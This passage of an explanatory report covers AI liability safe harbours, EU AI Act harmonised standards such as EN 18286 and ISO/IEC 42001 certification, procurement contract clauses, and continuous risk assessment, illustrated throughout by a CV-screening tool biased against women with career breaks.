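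Bills in Maryland, Illinois and Vermont concern product liability, where an injured person claims that a product was defective. In the common design Fryc describes, a developer earns protection by testing and auditing its system "consistent with industry best practices" and by sending the attorney general a data sheet on its uses, training data, risks and red-team results. A deployer only needs a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. In Maryland's HB 712, the protection is a rebuttable presumption that the system is not dangerous or defective, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows no progress on that bill beyond a hearing on 25 February. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590 were still active in the spring, after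 a similar House bill had stalled. However, FastDemocracy's *SB 3502* (2026) records no Senate vote on SB 3502 and no action after 14 April. Vermont's H 792 was pending when Fryc wrote, which was before Colorado replaced its act in May.

New York's S 1169, also pending at that time, would require developers and deployers to have a risk management policy that conforms with NIST's framework or another standard that the attorney general designates. A company that failed to conform would be in breach of the law, whereas in Texas it only loses one way to qualify for a defence.

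Connecticut's act offers companies less protection than most of these bills would, but it has passed. Arnold & Porter report that a court hearing an employment discrimination claim there may treat an employer's own anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor, though the employer can still lose.

### How American courts treat industry standards

Courts used industry standards to judge whether a defendant took reasonable care long before AI standards existed. Fryc quotes a South Carolina court that called such standards "often highly probative" of what care requires, and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as relevant "while not conclusive". Either side can use them. In the South Carolina case, *Elledge* (2000), the family of a girl injured on school playground equipment wanted to use safety guidelines against the school district. Similarly, a developer that advertises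 its use of the NIST framework gives its opponents a list of practices to check it against.

Following common industry practice does not fully protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

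Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the maker's care matters less. Most states still let the maker show that it met industry standards, but a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), where a carpenter had fallen through a mobile scaffold, a Pennsylvania court upheld the exclusion of evidence that the scaffold met industry standards.

Following standards can also affect punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Fryc cites three cases in which it was not enough to decide the question in the defendant's favor. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995), the company knowingly endangered people. These cases should worry a developer whose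 NIST file records a known bias, because the file shows both that the developer measured the problem and that it knew about it.

The cases Fryc cites make it likely that courts will admit the NIST framework as evidence, but they concern playgrounds, cruise ships, vehicles and the like, and in none of them did an AI company win because it followed such a framework. They therefore do not fully support Fryc's conclusion that courts already use documents like NIST's to define the standard of care, and that following them can decide most strict liability cases about AI. The framework may help even less against a discrimination claim based on unequal outcomes, because a careful process does not settle the main questions, which are whether the tool disadvantages women and whether the employer can justify using it.

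### Should following a framework be enough?

The argument for safe harbours follows from the problems that uncertainty causes. Suppose a safe harbour protects any developer that spends £20,000, the best level in the earlier example, on measures that work. Like a clear rule, it would lead the developer to spend that much whether the penalty was heavy or light. It would also give the developer a reason to pay now for testing that it might otherwise put off until a court had ruled.

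This works only if the measures that earn protection are the ones that reduce harm. If £10,000 of real care plus £2,000 of paperwork satisfies the framework, the developer will spend £12,000 and stop. The expected harm is then £40,000, and the total cost to society is £52,000, which is higher than under the vague test with either penalty. Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property lawyer quoted by PPC Land on the Illinois immunity bill, similarly warns of liability "reduced to compliance rituals".

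Colorado's 2024 defence reasonably required a company to find and cure an actual violation as well as follow the frameworks, so documents alone would not have been enough. But a company could still have released a poorly tested tool and relied on finding the problem before the attorney general did.

Another objection comes from the Maryland Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. It supports the idea behind HB 712 but opposes the bill's presumption, arguing that it shifts onto injured people a burden that manufacturers traditionally bear. Supporters can reply that a strong claim still succeeds because the presumption is rebuttable, but the developer has most of the evidence needed to rebut it. The woman in 140th place has never seen the training data or the test results, and would need a court order to get them before she could show that the developer's safeguards existed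 only on paper.

A legislature can avoid this by limiting the protection to public enforcement, as Colorado did in 2024. Applicants then keep all their private claims, but the company gets much less certainty, since it may fear a class action more than a fine. Giving companies full certainty about private claims always means taking something from the people who bring them. Reducing penalties for a company that followed a framework, while leaving compensation alone, seems a better compromise, because the company still has a reason to invest and applicants can still recover their losses.

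The last worry is that the law will lock in an outdated standard. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, and Colorado's 2024 act referred to the latest version of the NIST framework and let the attorney general designate other frameworks. This keeps the law current, but it lets NIST change what earns legal protection without a vote in either state. A company that matched the old edition could also fall short as soon as a new one comes out, without having changed anything, and the Texas clause includes no grace period.

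## What do standards and certificates prove?

Texas and Colorado pointed companies to existing frameworks from other bodies. The EU requests new standards, and the Commission then decides whether following one should earn legal protection. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, this protection is a rebuttable presumption of conformity.

A company can pay an outside auditor to certify it against an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. People easily confuse this with following a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, since both can involve a numbered standard on how a company manages its AI, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

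### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the UK. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. When the committee finishes a draft, anyone can comment through the national bodies, which then vote on the draft.

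The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. They explain the Act and point out problems, but have no vote and don't write the text. After the vote, the Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. Its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to use tests that others can reproduce. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried this assessment on all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together.

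If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption begins. If it fails, the Commission can refuse to cite it. The Commission could then write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, though it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

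The developer doesn't need a certificate to benefit from Article 40, which protects a system that conforms to the standard. It can check the system against the text itself and keep the evidence. It can also ignore the standard and meet the Act in some other way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

### What EN 18286 covers

The first standard to complete this route for the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. It supports Article 17, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for tasks including design, testing, data management and monitoring after release.

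CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in October 2025, equates quality with meeting all the Act's requirements for developers. Its clauses require a developer to work out which rules apply, assign responsibilities, train staff, plan each stage of the system's life, control suppliers, manage changes and report serious incidents. The developer of the CV tool would need a procedure that sets out who can approve a release, which tests must come first and what happens when the tool fails one.

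Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the Act that they cover, and the presumption extends only to those requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* identifies the main one as Article 17. Following the standard's clause on data management doesn't create a presumption that the CV tool's training data meet Article 10. A developer that follows the clause on addressing risks must still show under Article 9 that the residual risk is acceptable. Logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity have their own articles, and CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards to support them. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that "This standard changes everything" is therefore too strong. A developer that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption that it has the right procedures, but must prove the qualities of the tool itself by other means.

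Even the presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, is open to some doubt. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described Article 40 as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include quality management. But the Commission has assessed whether standards are fit to cover Article 17, and a recital of the 2026 amendments refers more broadly to a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". Once the Commission has cited the standard, an authority is unlikely to read Article 40 narrowly, though a court could.

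EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern the product and its design, not the company's competence or resources. The standard has whole clauses on both. They could hardly be left out, because Article 17 regulates the company's procedures, but they show how much a quality management standard differs from the usual product standard, which might set the strength of a helmet or the temperature of a toaster.

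### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The duties for hiring tools and other Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. By then the developer of the CV tool would have had a quality management standard that the Commission had not yet cited, and no finished standards on risk, data or logging.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite the late standards as one reason for changing the Act. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems, and together these delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the new deadlines as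 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. That would have spared developers from complying without guidance, but it would also have given any company on the drafting committee that disliked the duties a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they allow the duties to start before the standards are ready. They also make rejected applicants wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, whenever the standards are finished.

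Apart from EN 18286, the standards were at these stages when Danish Standards described them on 10 July 2026:

| Subject | Draft | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July |
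| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, comments under review |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

General accuracy and robustness, which Tamponi and colleagues found so poorly defined in Article 15, do not appear on the list at all.

EN 18286 took about a year from its consultation draft to its citation. If the drafts on bias and data went out for consultation in September 2026 and move at the same pace, the Commission will cite them in about September 2027, less than three months before the CV tool has to comply. That leaves little time to retest a tool, let alone retrain it. The drafts may take even longer, because a committee can probably agree on quality management procedures more easily than on how to measure bias. The Commission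 told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps, which would help developers but would not give them the presumption.

### When a developer may assess itself

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the developer does it alone, so no outside body sees the CV tool before employers start using it. The developer checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation meets the Act's requirements, and that the design and the plan for post-market monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database.

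Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. The developer of a system that picks out faces in a station crowd can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can demand access to training data and run its own tests. It issues a certificate valid for up to four years.

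Late standards therefore have opposite effects on the two developers. If the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are still missing in December 2027, the biometric developer must go to an outside body because nobody has settled what is enough. The developer of the CV tool faces the same uncertainty but may still decide alone whether its safeguards are sufficient. Legislators presumably wanted to avoid overwhelming the few notified bodies with every hiring tool and credit score in Europe. As a result, the outside check is absent in the uses where a developer's own judgement about discrimination matters most.

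AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the product law already requires. According to the European Union's 2026 recitals, if that law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards without an outside body, the manufacturer can usually still do so. The recitals also let notified bodies under those product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so notified bodies that want to keep doing this work will need designation under the AI Act.

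### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard from 2023 for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI, so both the developer of the CV tool and the employer could seek a certificate. The organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers, adopt a policy, make people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must record which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between men and women.

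A certification audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples files to see whether staff follow the procedures. The auditor might pick three of the developer's recent releases and ask for the impact assessment, test report and approval for each. If a test report is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, and the developer must resolve any major ones before it gets the certificate. Certificates last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

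ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, which already cover impartiality and the conduct of audits. Audit teams must know both AI and auditing, and certifiers must allow enough time for the size of the organisation and the AI it works with. This should prevent a generalist from certifying a large developer after a brief review of its policies, but the audit still covers only the management system.

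An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the European Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission considered whether the standard could cover Article 17 but concluded that it was unsuitable because it differs from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO standards on management systems define risk as the effect of uncertainty, often on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose the developer of the CV tool thinks there is a 1% chance that a rejected applicant will sue and win £200,000. The expected loss to the business is £2,000, which the developer may reasonably accept. The harm to the applicants is the same whether or not any of them sues. ISO/IEC 42001 does require the developer to assess the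 impact on individuals, so a conscientious developer would not overlook them. But the developer decides what to do about the result in light of its own objectives, whereas Article 17 exists to make it comply with the law.

A certified company can still reuse much of its work. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft allows a developer to add the new requirements to an existing quality system.

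### How a certified company can sell a biased tool

Suppose the developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows every procedure behind it. Testing finds that 33% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women reach the shortlist. The gap is within the developer's limit of five percentage points, so a manager signs the release. The auditor later finds the test report, the limit and the signature in the file.

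Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 qualified women have taken a career break. Women without a break are shortlisted at the same 33% rate as men, so 297 of the 900 get through. Only three of the 100 women with a break do. The total is 300, or 30%, as in the test report. The overall figure doesn't show that the entire gap between men and women comes from women with a career break, whose chances have fallen from 33% to 3%.

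Nobody at the company has broken a procedure. The impact assessment listed sex, age and ethnicity, but nobody thought of career breaks. An experienced auditor might ask about them, but would have no grounds to record a nonconformity if the company had followed a reasonable method for choosing groups. The certificate may not even cover the CV tool, because a company can limit its scope to particular departments or products, so an employer should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

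Following EN 18286 would improve the odds somewhat. Its draft has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and a group representing parents who return to work would probably raise career breaks early. But the annex is "informative", which in a standard means it is optional. The bias standard may eventually require tests on smaller groups, but someone would still have to choose the groups, and a developer that tests enough of them will find some large gaps by chance.

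The certificate still has some value. An uncertified company may never have tested for a gap, and the file gives an authority or a court a place to start. But whether certified companies cause less harm is an empirical question, which an audit of procedures cannot settle.

### Who should decide what is enough?

A presumption of conformity gives power to the people who write the standard. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of the AI standards, and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to require a balance of interests.

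The secrecy is undisputed. According to the European Commission, even the committee's own online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. The dominance of industry is harder to establish. The Commission has no official figures, but it cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients, and the results are on the closed platform. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

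The Commission's main defence is that writing technical standards requires people who build the technology. If it applied its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules here, AI developers could not take part. It also points out that a small-business association chairs the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, that the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and that the EU helps pay for such organisations to participate. The consumer group ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year for work on standards of all kinds.

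Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho largely accepted this. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration and judged that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The decision also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, takes its title from that point. Publishing affiliations would take little effort and exclude no one, so it's hard to see why the Commission should stop at encouragement. The Commission can refuse a bad standard, which is a real safeguard, but it cannot tell the drafters what to write instead, and a refusal would add to years of delay.

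Money is a more practical barrier, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the standards and a small developer may have to buy several just to find out what the presumption covers. The Court of Justice weakened this arrangement in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), holding that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after it has cited them. On that reading, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, while the drafts on bias and risk management are still outside the ruling. People who want to change a standard need to read it before the vote, so access after citation comes too late for them, although they can comment during the public consultation.

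A deeper objection is that fundamental rights do not belong in a technical standard. Engineers can agree on how to measure the gap between men and women on a shortlist, but deciding how large a gap the law should tolerate is a judgement about equality. If the bias standard includes a numerical limit, a private committee will have made that judgement for the whole EU. Otherwise the developer makes it, and may claim the presumption of conformity for having followed the prescribed steps. The Commission has demanded standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is a reason to include a limit, but one that suits a hiring tool could be indefensible for a tool that helps a judge.

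The best reply is that the presumption has limits. An authority can rebut it, and governments and the Parliament can object to the standard. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, not to equality law, so a woman whom the tool marked down for a career break can still bring a discrimination claim. Her right to do so protects her better than the standard does, provided she finds out what happened. These limits also suggest that the standard should prescribe the measurements and records, while legislators or courts decide what gap is acceptable.

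The remaining complaint is that general standards ignore context. EN 18286 applies to every sector, so its clauses are the same for a hiring tool and for software that controls a power grid. Some planned standards are more specific. Computer vision has its own draft, and the European Union's 2026 recitals call for standards that combine the AI Act with product laws. The combined standards will help makers of medical devices and machinery, but recruitment is not a regulated product, and the Danish list includes no recruitment standard. An employer that wants a hiring tool tested for career breaks will have to ask the developer for that test.

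## What can contracts settle between developers and deployers?

The best time for the employer to ask for that test is before signing the contract for the tool, because afterwards the developer has little reason to do the extra work. The employer is responsible for rejections made with a system whose design, training data and updates it cannot see. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note that intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights may prevent a customer from getting full information from a vendor. Many organisations are in this position. Okoro and Radeljić cite a 2024 survey by two UK financial regulators in which 75% of responding firms used AI, and outside companies helped implement about a third of the uses.

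A contract can also turn an open-ended duty into a specific one. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to take "appropriate" measures, whereas a contract can require the developer to run a particular test by 1 March and let the employer stop paying if the developer misses the deadline.

### What each clause does

Two templates for public buyers show what such terms can look like. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) follow the AI Act closely. They are voluntary, and Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that they bind only parties that put them in a contract. The US template is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government. It covers large language models and products built on them when they handle government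 data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow.

A permitted-use clause limits the tool to the jobs and countries for which the developer has tested it. Following the clause protects applicants, and if the employer breaches it, the clause still protects the developer. The employer also has a reason to comply, because under Article 25 of the AI Act a deployer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use is likely to become its provider. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs could therefore take on all the duties of a developer.

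A performance clause states how well the tool must work and where it is known to fail. This is the weakest part of the EU template. Its annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy", so the buyer has to set those levels. Article 9 leaves open who decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and the template gives that decision to the supplier. A public body that copies the text unchanged therefore lets the supplier judge how much risk its applicants should bear. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls this kind of template a "conveyor belt" that carries the Act's shortcomings into public contracts.

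Access to documentation lets the buyer check the seller's claims. Under the EU template the supplier hands over signed and dated test reports and the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people, in enough detail for an outsider to assess compliance. Audit rights go further. The buyer may audit once a year, or whenever the supplier substantially modifies the system, and may interview staff and visit the premises. It pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. (Whether such auditors are independent enough is a separate problem.)

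The GSA clause gives the government the right to run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. The government can also suspend use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Testing is cheaper than a site visit, and for a CV tool it is probably worth more, since an employer can learn a lot by submitting the same CV twice with one detail changed.

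Notice of changes matters because an update can undo earlier testing. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must report a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its guardrails within seven days of identifying it, so the warning may come after the harm. When a model is replaced, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains, the contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. Zava cites a recent case in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. A CV tool built on that model would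 have had 61 days to move to another, but an employer with no tests of its own could have made little use of that time.

Contracts can require notice when a system fails. The GSA clause allows 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms. Under the EU template, a supplier that suspects the system no longer conforms must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. Neither rule clearly covers the case an employer should worry about most, in which a different customer discovers that the tool marks down applicants for career breaks and the developer fixes it for that customer without telling the others. A good clause would require the developer to tell every customer about the problem.

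No one can investigate later unless records are kept. If the logs are on the developer's servers, the employer depends on the contract to get them. The EU template requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hand them over. Real-time access is optional. Subcontractor clauses extend the same duties to companies further up the chain. GSA limits this to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor stays responsible for them.

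An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider makes a claim. The supplier's indemnity in the EU template covers intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights". Discrimination is not on that list, so a claim by the woman in 140th place probably falls outside it. A wider indemnity may still be worth little if the contract caps liability. Suppose the employer pays £30,000 a year for the tool, the cap is one year's fees, and 40 rejected applicants each win £10,000. The employer owes £400,000 and recovers at most £30,000. A low cap also weakens the developer's reason to take care, much as a light penalty does.

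Exit clauses govern what happens when the contract ends. GSA requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including copies and any model weights tuned on it, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This suits a buyer worried about secrets, but in recruitment it could destroy evidence that a rejected applicant needs. An employer's contract should require the developer to stop using the CVs at once but keep the records of decisions until the time for bringing claims has passed.

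### Three clauses for the CV tool

For the employer in the example, the most valuable terms are those that reveal a problem while the tool is in use. Liability terms matter too, but they only move money after somebody has proved the harm, and a rejected applicant seldom can without records. The clause on performance might read:

> Before the employer starts using the tool, and every three months afterwards, the developer will use it to score 200 CVs that the employer chooses from qualified past applicants. The developer will then score copies that differ only in showing a two-year career break. If the shortlisting rate for the copies is more than five percentage points lower than for the originals, the employer may stop using and paying for the tool until the developer corrects it.

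Comparing real groups of applicants would be less reliable here. If 15% of applicants are qualified, half of those are women and a tenth of those women have taken a break, then 2,000 applications include only about 15 qualified women who have taken a break. The altered copies give 200 comparisons. At the shortlisting rates in the earlier example, 33% without a break and 3% with one, about 66 of the originals and about six of the copies would be shortlisted. The five-point limit is a placeholder, and setting such thresholds properly is part of continuous risk assessment.

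Next, the clause on changes:

> The developer will give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, the training data or how the tool calculates scores. During that time the employer may use both versions and repeat the career-break test. The developer will keep the old version running until the new one passes. It may install an urgent security fix at once if it tells the employer the same day.

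This asks for more than GSA obtained because, except for urgent security fixes, the developer must give notice before a change and keep the old version available until the new one has passed. A developer that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise that. In that case the employer should at least ask for a copy of the other company's notice and a right to end the contract without penalty if no version passes.

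The last clause concerns individual applicants:

> For every applicant, the developer will keep the CV as the tool read it, the score, the version of the tool and the main factors behind the score. It will keep these for three years, even if this contract ends sooner, and supply them within five working days of a request. The employer may show them to the applicant, a regulator or a court.

The three-year retention period matches Colorado's new law. An employer in Dublin or London would have to justify keeping personal data for that long, and could choose a shorter period tied to the deadline for discrimination claims. The permission to disclose is important because developers often treat scoring factors as trade secrets. The European Commission's template has a similar but optional term, which obliges the supplier to help explain decisions and lets the buyer share the information with the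 people affected. A public body can therefore adopt the template without the part that helps applicants most directly.

### Where the law requires a contract

The oldest of these requirements concerns personal data. Article 28 of the EU and UK GDPR applies when one organisation processes personal data on another's behalf, as the developer does when it ranks CVs on the employer's instructions. The employer may use only a developer that provides "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. This is another open-ended test, but the article also lists what the contract must contain. The developer must act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, help the employer respond to people who exercise their rights, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also allow audits and supply the information needed to demonstrate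 compliance. It needs the employer's permission to use a subcontractor, must impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor, and stays liable to the employer if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

An employer in Dublin or London therefore has a legal basis for demanding several of the clauses above, even if the developer's standard terms omit them. But Article 28 protects the data in the CV, and does not require the contract to specify how well the tool ranks people or when its model will change, so a developer could meet every item on the list and still supply a tool that marks candidates down for career breaks.

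Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25(4) does not cover the developer's contract with the employer that uses the system, so the employer has to rely on the instructions for use that the Act requires and on whatever else it can negotiate.

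Even between developer and supplier, the rule is hard to apply. Suppose the CV tool runs on a language model that the developer rents through a cloud company. The developer has a contract with the cloud company but none with the company that trained the model, and may not be able to see the model's logs. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) recommends that each company obtain from its own supplier the information its customer needs. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the developer of the high-risk system, so Schnurr wants guidance on how far up the chain the duty extends. For personal data, GDPR Article 28 already makes each company bind the next by contract and take responsibility for it. A similar rule seems workable for test results and known faults.

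Schnurr also sets out what model suppliers might share with developers. A supplier could disclose the model's intended purpose, the risks it has found and the tests it has run to help the developer manage risk. It could also disclose gaps in the training data and the results of bias tests to help with data quality. It should report updates and newly found faults without being asked, because the developer cannot ask about a change it does not know about. More sensitive details could go to a trusted third party that checks them and reports the result. The supplier could refuse a request that is not necessary for a specific obligation under the Act.

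Two of Schnurr's proposals would narrow the rule considerably. A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract with the developer concerning the high-risk system, and it could exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service unless its conduct showed that it had accepted them. Narrowing the rule makes sense because an AI agent might briefly call a search engine while checking an applicant's former employer, and the search company can hardly negotiate a written agreement for that. But the proposals would also let a large model company avoid Article 25(4) by adding a line to its standard terms, leaving the CV developer to find another model. The CERRE project had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, though they would suit companies that supply AI to many customers.

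The Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026 Schnurr still treated them as a future task, but noted that developers were already asking their suppliers for clarity. Such terms would help small developers most, because large suppliers would find it harder to dismiss a request for terms that the AI Office had recommended.

### What a contract cannot change

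A contract cannot remove a statutory duty. If the AI Act makes the employer responsible for human oversight, the employer still answers to the authority even if the developer has agreed to handle it. Osborne Clarke's *How to implement contract safeguards ahead of upcoming European AI laws* (2024), written while the Act was a draft, makes the same point about a company that sells a system built by someone else. The seller keeps the risk of enforcement and can only recover its losses from the builder afterwards. The firm therefore advises the seller to demand unlimited liability and an indemnity from the builder, which the builder has strong reason to resist.

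The applicant is not a party to the contract. English law allows a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce a term, but commercial contracts usually exclude this. If the developer skips the career-break test, only the employer can complain under the contract, not the woman in 140th place. The employer may prefer to stay quiet, because a complaint would create a record that its own rejections were suspect.

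Terms also depend on who needs the deal more. GSA published its first draft in March 2026, and industry strongly resisted it. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June GSA had added an exception for trade secrets, a cap on the costs of removing a system, and a chance for contractors to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract for cause. The October version set that cap at 25% of the affected order and required only "reasonable efforts" towards accurate answers. The government did gain more power to suspend a system. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the problem, and the final clause has no such limit. Still, one of the largest buyers in the world had to concede this much, so an employer with three offices will mostly get the developer's standard terms.

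Sanchez-Graells calls the use of procurement to control AI "regulation by contract" and doubts that it works even for governments. In the blog post *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, he argues that this approach assumes a public buyer strong enough to set the rules, when in practice the seller often proposes the benchmarks and then assesses itself against them. He also cites the UK's National Audit Office, which found that too few people in government have the skills to buy digital technology. Private buyers may be no better prepared. The UN working group whose 2025 report he discusses found that businesses were largely buying and using AI without checking its effects on human rights. Businesses that haven't checked for these risks are unlikely to negotiate contract clauses about them.

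The templates show what buyers ask for, but not whether applicants fare better as a result. Cybersecurity has a longer record of safeguards imposed by contract. From the end of 2017, the US Defense Department required contractors that held its sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard, but mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. The department began phasing certification requirements into its contracts in November 2025. This record shows whether contractors took the promised measures, but not how many breaches those measures prevented. It does suggest that an employer with limited bargaining power should use it to get terms it can check for itself, such as the test with altered CVs, before asking for a broad promise that the tool complies with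 the law.

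## How is risk assessed continuously?

An employer should repeat the test with altered CVs every few months, because a tool that passes once may fail later. A one-off impact assessment misses this. Suppose the developer completes one in January, before release, and records a gap of three percentage points between qualified men and women. In April the developer moves the tool to a newer language model, and in May the employer starts using it for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs. The gap may now be ten points, but the assessment on file still gives it as three because nobody has measured it since January.

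Continuous assessment means repeating the risk assessment for as long as the tool is in use. Someone has to decide how often to repeat it and how many cases to check, which they can partly calculate.

### The cycle and its triggers

The developer starts by identifying hazards, such as the tool marking down applicants who have taken a career break. It then estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is. At the shortlisting rates in the earlier example, about 30 in every 100 qualified women with a break lose a place they would otherwise have had. Next, the developer treats the risk, perhaps by hiding employment dates from the model, and tests whether this worked. Hiding the dates may not be enough, because a model can often infer a gap from other details in a CV. If the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it releases the tool and monitors it. When a trigger occurs, the developer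 repeats the process from the start.

| Trigger | Example with the CV tool | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer switches to a newer language model | All the tests from before release, with both versions scoring the same CVs |
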